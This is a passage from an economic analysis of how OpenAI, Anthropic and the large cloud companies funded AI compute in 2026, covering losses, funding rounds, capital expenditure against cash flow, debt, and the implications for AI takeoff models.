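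The larger figure is the one comparable to Anthropic's operating loss of $0.6 billion, because both include stock-based pay. On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost 109% of its revenue, while Anthropic made a profit equal to 15% of its revenue. Neither of OpenAI's figures measures its cash use, because paying staff in shares takes no cash, and payments for equipment or future computing capacity can be made long before they count as a cost.

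OpenAI's adjusted loss shrank relative to its revenue but grew in dollars. The loss was 150% of revenue in the second quarter. Revenue then grew by almost 50% and costs by only 24%, but costs were so much larger to begin with that they rose by more dollars than revenue did.

### A rule with a growth test

OpenAI's spending suggests a mixed funding rule. Investors cover whatever the lab plans to spend as long as its recent revenue growth is above some threshold. If growth falls below it, they stop, and the lab has to pay for its spending from revenue and savings. In the worked model, by contrast, investors who add a fixed amount per dollar of revenue reduce their funding gradually when revenue is lower than expected.

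Without savings or investors, OpenAI might have to cut its compute spending by about two-thirds, even if its revenue didn't fall. Its third-quarter costs, excluding stock-based pay, were $20.9 billion. If $12.5 billion of that went to compute, a quarter of the planned $50 billion, its other costs were $8.4 billion. Revenue at a $50 billion annual run rate is $12.5 billion a quarter, which would leave $4.1 billion for compute after those other costs.

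Slower growth would reduce OpenAI's funding, but it may also reduce some of its compute bills. Friar writes that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears, and the investor Gene Munster told Fortune (2026) that its compute contracts depend on its growth rate. Outsiders can't tell how much of the spending OpenAI could cancel, though.

People inside the company may have worried about this in the spring. Fortune (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and that Friar had warned colleagues about paying for future computing contracts. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the claims "ridiculous".

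### Two funding rounds

OpenAI raised money twice in 2026, in very different conditions.

| | Growth in run rate beforehand | State of the fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | about 19% in three months | $122 billion committed, at a valuation of $852 billion |
| September | more than 70% in three months | seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more |
| End of October | flat for one month | target cut to $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion |
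| Start of December | flat for two months | about $11 billion received, deadline extended |

If investors looked only at the latest three months of growth, the rule would wrongly predict that the autumn round would go better than the spring one. The huge spring round closed after a slow quarter, and the autumn round ran into trouble just after a fast one. The rule does better if investors look at a whole year, because OpenAI's run rate more than tripled in 2025 but grew only about 2.5-fold in the first eleven months of 2026. A modeler using this rule therefore has to choose the period over which investors measure growth, and that choice can reverse the prediction.

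The timing also makes it hard to blame the autumn difficulties on flat revenue alone. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments in October as AI stocks fell. The restatement of OpenAI's run rate from $70 billion to $50 billion that month may also have damaged investors' trust. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to many of the same investors. Flat revenue better explains the slow progress in November, provided investors saw the monthly figures before the press did.

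OpenAI was asking investors to value it almost 50% higher than in March. Investors who refuse to pay that much might still buy at the March valuation of $852 billion, where raising $20 billion would mean selling 2.3% of the company instead of 1.6%. The slow round therefore doesn't prove that investors have stopped funding OpenAI, and a model that treats outside capital as either available or unavailable is too crude. A model could instead let weak growth lower the lab's share price, so that existing owners give up more of the company for each dollar raised.

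Some investors might keep funding OpenAI through a slow period, when an ordinary fund would wait for better results, because they want to win a large customer or attract data centers. Amazon and Nvidia, which led the spring round with SoftBank, also sell OpenAI computing capacity or chips, according to OpenAI (2026). The largest backers of the autumn round are likely to be from the United Arab Emirates, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new capacity there.

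Two rounds at one company are too few to separate all these influences. Testing the rule would require data from several labs and several slowdowns, preferably including some when stock markets were calm. The two rounds are, however, evidence against a fixed ratio of outside capital to revenue. The spring commitments were about five times OpenAI's run rate. By autumn the run rate had doubled, but the revised target was only 0.4 times the new rate.

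OpenAI disputes that it has stopped growing. It told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into a more diversified business, and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Revenue could still have been flat since that quarter ended in September. Two months is also a short period. OpenAI's growth was slow in the first half of the year and then jumped, so another successful product could restart it.

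Even if its run rate stayed flat at $50 billion, OpenAI would bring in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and almost exactly meet its $35 billion revenue forecast for the year. Its $105 billion forecast for 2027 is much more demanding. To meet it, OpenAI's run rate would have to grow steadily from $50 billion to around $190 billion over the year, an increase of about 3.8-fold.

### What the savings pay for

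The capital OpenAI raised in the spring delays the effect of a growth test. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, though not all of this is necessarily cash. It began the year with about $25 billion in cash. Adding the full $122 billion raised in the spring and subtracting three-quarters of the year's expected cash use gives about $113 billion, so the rest may be borrowed money or other assets.

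OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, presumably if it meets its revenue forecast. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and spending didn't change, it would need $95 billion instead. Its savings could cover that, because the $11 billion it has received in the new round roughly pays for the last quarter of 2026. But the money would run out in 2028. So a fall in growth could take more than a year to force a cut in compute spending.

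OpenAI's plan through 2030 still needs investors or lenders. Sacra cites a September report that OpenAI expected negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Its opening cash, the full spring round and the $11 billion come to about $158 billion, leaving a gap of about $120 billion. Because OpenAI has to order data centers years before it uses them, doubts about filling that gap could reduce its orders well before its cash runs out. So far, OpenAI has instead raised its planned compute spending through 2030 to $750 billion.

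## The large cloud companies, which pay from other profits and then from debt

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so much of the money they raise goes to the companies that own the chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle are the largest builders of data centers, and until recently they paid for nearly all of them with profits from advertising, software, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. The takeoff models have no separate term for this money, although it funded much of the build-up while AI products still earned little.

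Almost none of Meta's money comes from selling AI. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Alphabet's segment for Search and YouTube made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the quarter (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026), while Google Cloud made about $11.1 billion. The cloud matters more at Amazon, where it earned $17.8 billion of the $28.1 billion operating profit (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft made $45.9 billion, and its Azure cloud platform brought in 36% of revenue, based on figures in Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

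These businesses are far larger than the labs. The five companies generated about $420 billion of operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2025, judging by the figures for dividends and share buybacks in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had less than $18 billion in revenue in all of 2025.

A modeler could treat the other profits as an additional source of funds that starts out large and depends only loosely on AI progress. Better AI helps Meta choose which ads to show, but advertisers would keep paying if its language models stopped improving. Cloud profits are harder to classify because they come partly from AI labs' payments for compute. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion and lost more than it spent on compute, so some of Microsoft's operating cash flow came from OpenAI's investors.

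### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated when the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow. It fitted exponential curves to both series, using company filings from the second quarter of 2023, around the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. The fitted curves cross around the third quarter of 2026.

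The crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on where the cash-flow curve starts between early 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. Adjusting for seasonal patterns, such as Amazon's strong holiday quarter, delays it by about three months. Epoch AI presented the dates as extrapolations, because AI spending could itself make cash flow grow faster.

The table compares the company dates with free cash flow in the third quarter. Oracle's quarter ended in August, and its figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The other companies' figures come from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

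| | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends | Free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already crossed | −5.4 |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |
| Total | third quarter of 2026 | −31.5 |

The prediction for the group was right. According to Ehsan, the companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Removing the third-quarter deficit from these totals leaves a surplus of roughly $17 billion for the first half.

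Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, three quarters ahead of its trend, and Meta's turned negative a year ahead of its trend. Alphabet would have nearly broken even in the third quarter without a $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory. Meta counts repayments on some leases as capital expenditure and Epoch AI doesn't, so Meta's free cash flow may have been closer to zero on Epoch AI's measure.

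The group forecast also benefited from errors that partly offset each other. Ehsan's figures imply that capital expenditure doubled from the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, while operating cash flow grew 29%. Both grew faster than their trends, and the extra spending moved the crossing date earlier while the extra cash flow moved it later.

If capital expenditure and operating cash flow start out equal and then grow at Epoch AI's rates, the share of spending that operations can't cover after t years is

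1 − (1.23 ÷ 1.70)^t.

The share of spending financed by outside capital would be 28% after one year, 48% after two and 62% after three, before any dividends. The cloud companies would therefore go from funding their own spending to relying mostly on outside capital in a little over two years.

Analysts mostly expected spending growth to slow before then. Estimates collected by FactSet (2026), a financial data company, put the five companies' capital expenditure at more than $690 billion in their 2026 fiscal years and more than $900 billion in 2028, which implies growth of about 14% a year. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects free cash flow to recover by 2029.

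### Bonds, new shares and leases

The companies first freed up money by cutting share buybacks, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026. The saving offset 43% of the fall in free cash flow.

The large cloud companies also borrowed much more. FactSet found that their new debt rose from 9% of capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026, bringing their total debt to about $700 billion. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. At the end of October, Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017, even though cash from its operations still covered its spending.

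Alphabet raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June, the largest share sale ever by a listed company. About $40 billion of that is mainly to cover taxes on employees' shares, which frees cash for other uses, and the rest is for general purposes such as data centers. Meta plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to fund investment.

Leases let a company expand without paying for buildings up front. By July, the five companies had signed about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that didn't yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets. Alphabet, which also backs the rent on some of Anthropic's data centers, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). It had a further $152 billion in obligations, including leases that hadn't started.

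Oracle's customers fund part of its capital expenditure. The company plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion this fiscal year but expects to use no more than $70 billion of its own cash, according to 龙, in *甲骨文电话会*. Customers cover the rest by paying in advance or bringing their own chips. If such a customer is a lab that spends more than it earns, the lab's investors are paying for the data center before it opens.

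Four of the five companies can probably borrow much more, since their debts are around one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Oracle owes much more relative to its earnings, largely because it is building for OpenAI, and S&P cut its rating in July to one step above junk. But even the stronger companies' borrowing could grow quickly. If capital expenditure and cash flow both start at $720 billion a year and follow Epoch AI's trends, spending exceeds cash flow by about $340 billion in the first year, nearly half of what all five companies owed by mid-2026.

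The safety of that debt depends partly on how long chips stay useful. FactSet puts spending on processors and servers at $380 billion in 2026. At today's prices, replacing that equipment every six years would cost about $63 billion a year, and replacing it every three years about $127 billion. Recent evidence favors the longer life. When Oracle's contracts for graphics chips expired in the quarter to August, it renewed or resold them at prices 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. The higher prices partly reflect the current shortage, though, and could fall once supply catches up.

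### Falling share prices and unchanged plans

Investors reacted badly to several of the October results. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company listed, according to *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026). Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes a sharp fall in Meta's shares.

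Alphabet's advertising revenue and earnings per share had also missed expectations, so cash flow wasn't the only cause. A JPMorgan specialist whom Ehsan quotes thought investors cared much more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. The two can diverge for years. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, but only $8.4 billion of depreciation counted against its profit.

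The fall in Alphabet's market value from about $4.0 trillion to $3.5 trillion did little to reduce its ability to raise money. Raising $50 billion would mean selling 1.4% of the company instead of 1.2%. A similar fall would matter much more to a lab that has to sell a tenth of itself to fund one year of spending.

Fitzgerald tracked the spending plans of the four largest companies for 2026:

| $ billion | January | July | October |
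|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

The plans barely changed in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft lowered its figure only because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late. The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion.

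This is weak evidence that share prices don't affect spending, because Alphabet and Meta announced their plans before their own shares fell. Amazon, which held its call on the day Alphabet's shares fell, kept its $220 billion plan and said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. But it had not yet seen how its own investors would respond, and a company can't easily cancel chips and buildings due within two months. Plans for 2028 would be a better test.

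### The labs' share of the world's compute

For a few years, the labs' compute can grow faster than the cloud companies' spending if the labs use a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Including xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models, systems that recommend posts and ads, and AI for fields such as biology.

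If a group of labs starts with a share s and its compute grows L-fold a year while the world's grows W-fold, it reaches 80% after

ln(0.8 ÷ s) ÷ ln(L ÷ W)

years. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled that year. Epoch AI thinks 70% growth in spending is consistent with world growth between twofold and threefold. The table assumes fourfold growth for the labs and uses 45% as an illustrative share for the leading five.

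| Growth in the world's compute | Years for OpenAI and Anthropic, from 20% | Years for the leading five labs, from 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The second column overstates the room for growth if Google's and Meta's labs also want more compute, since their parent companies can stop renting chips out. If all five labs keep growing fourfold, that room could run out as early as 2027.

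After that, the leading labs' computation can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI has measured a 49% yearly gain in computation per dollar since 2023. At that rate, capital expenditure would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 each year (4 divided by 1.49) for the world's supply of computation to quadruple annually. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about 18% of a $110 trillion world economy, not far below the 24% that GATE's planner would invest.

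If computation per dollar grew by only 30% a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, spending would have to triple annually and would reach $29 trillion in 2030. Even if computation per dollar doubled every year, spending would reach $8 trillion in 2030, eight times the starting point.

No source of funds discussed so far grows that fast from such a high base. The next table shows what slower spending growth would mean once the labs' share stops rising. It uses the 49% gain and assumes algorithms improve threefold a year, with no speed-up from AI doing research. The last column gives the time needed to cover Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute.

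| Growth in capital expenditure | Growth in compute | Years to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold a year | 4-fold | 3.7 |
| 70% a year, the recent trend | 2.5-fold | 4.5 |
| 23% a year, in line with operating cash flow | 1.8-fold | 5.4 |
| None | 1.5-fold | 6.2 |

If the cloud companies could spend only what their operations brought in, the takeoff would therefore take about 11 months longer than on the recent trend. The bottom row is slightly pessimistic for the first few years, because flat spending would still add to the stock of chips.

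### Construction takes time whoever pays

A lab that rents an existing data center, as Anthropic did with xAI's, hardly has to wait for compute. Once the labs use most of the existing compute, they have to wait for someone to build more. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months and building a data center takes one to two years. When a single lab's compute investment approaches $300 billion, the industry may need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

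Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting on average. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer construction times to delay this until about 2035.

Growth slows here because the delay lengthens; a fixed delay would only postpone growth, as in the worked model. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the larger project also takes a year longer to build, the increase takes 3.9 years, and growth falls to 1.8-fold a year. With the same added year, orders that grow fourfold a year would produce deliveries that grow only 2.4-fold. The calculation doesn't depend on the source of funding, so it applies equally to a lab spending its revenue and one spending its investors' money.

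On this calculation, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2032. Epoch AI's later date makes more sense if investors also wait to see what each round of building earns before they pay for the next. That part of the argument does depend on funding, and Alphabet's $924 billion in purchase commitments suggest that some buyers aren't waiting.

Construction times might also grow more slowly than Epoch AI assumes. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. If each tenfold increase added only four months, which Epoch AI considers plausible, growth would slow only from 2.2-fold to 2.0-fold. OpenAI's compute spending has since grown about threefold a year, so the slowdown isn't visible yet. But some delays already have little to do with money. Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter when its suppliers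 delivered capacity late.
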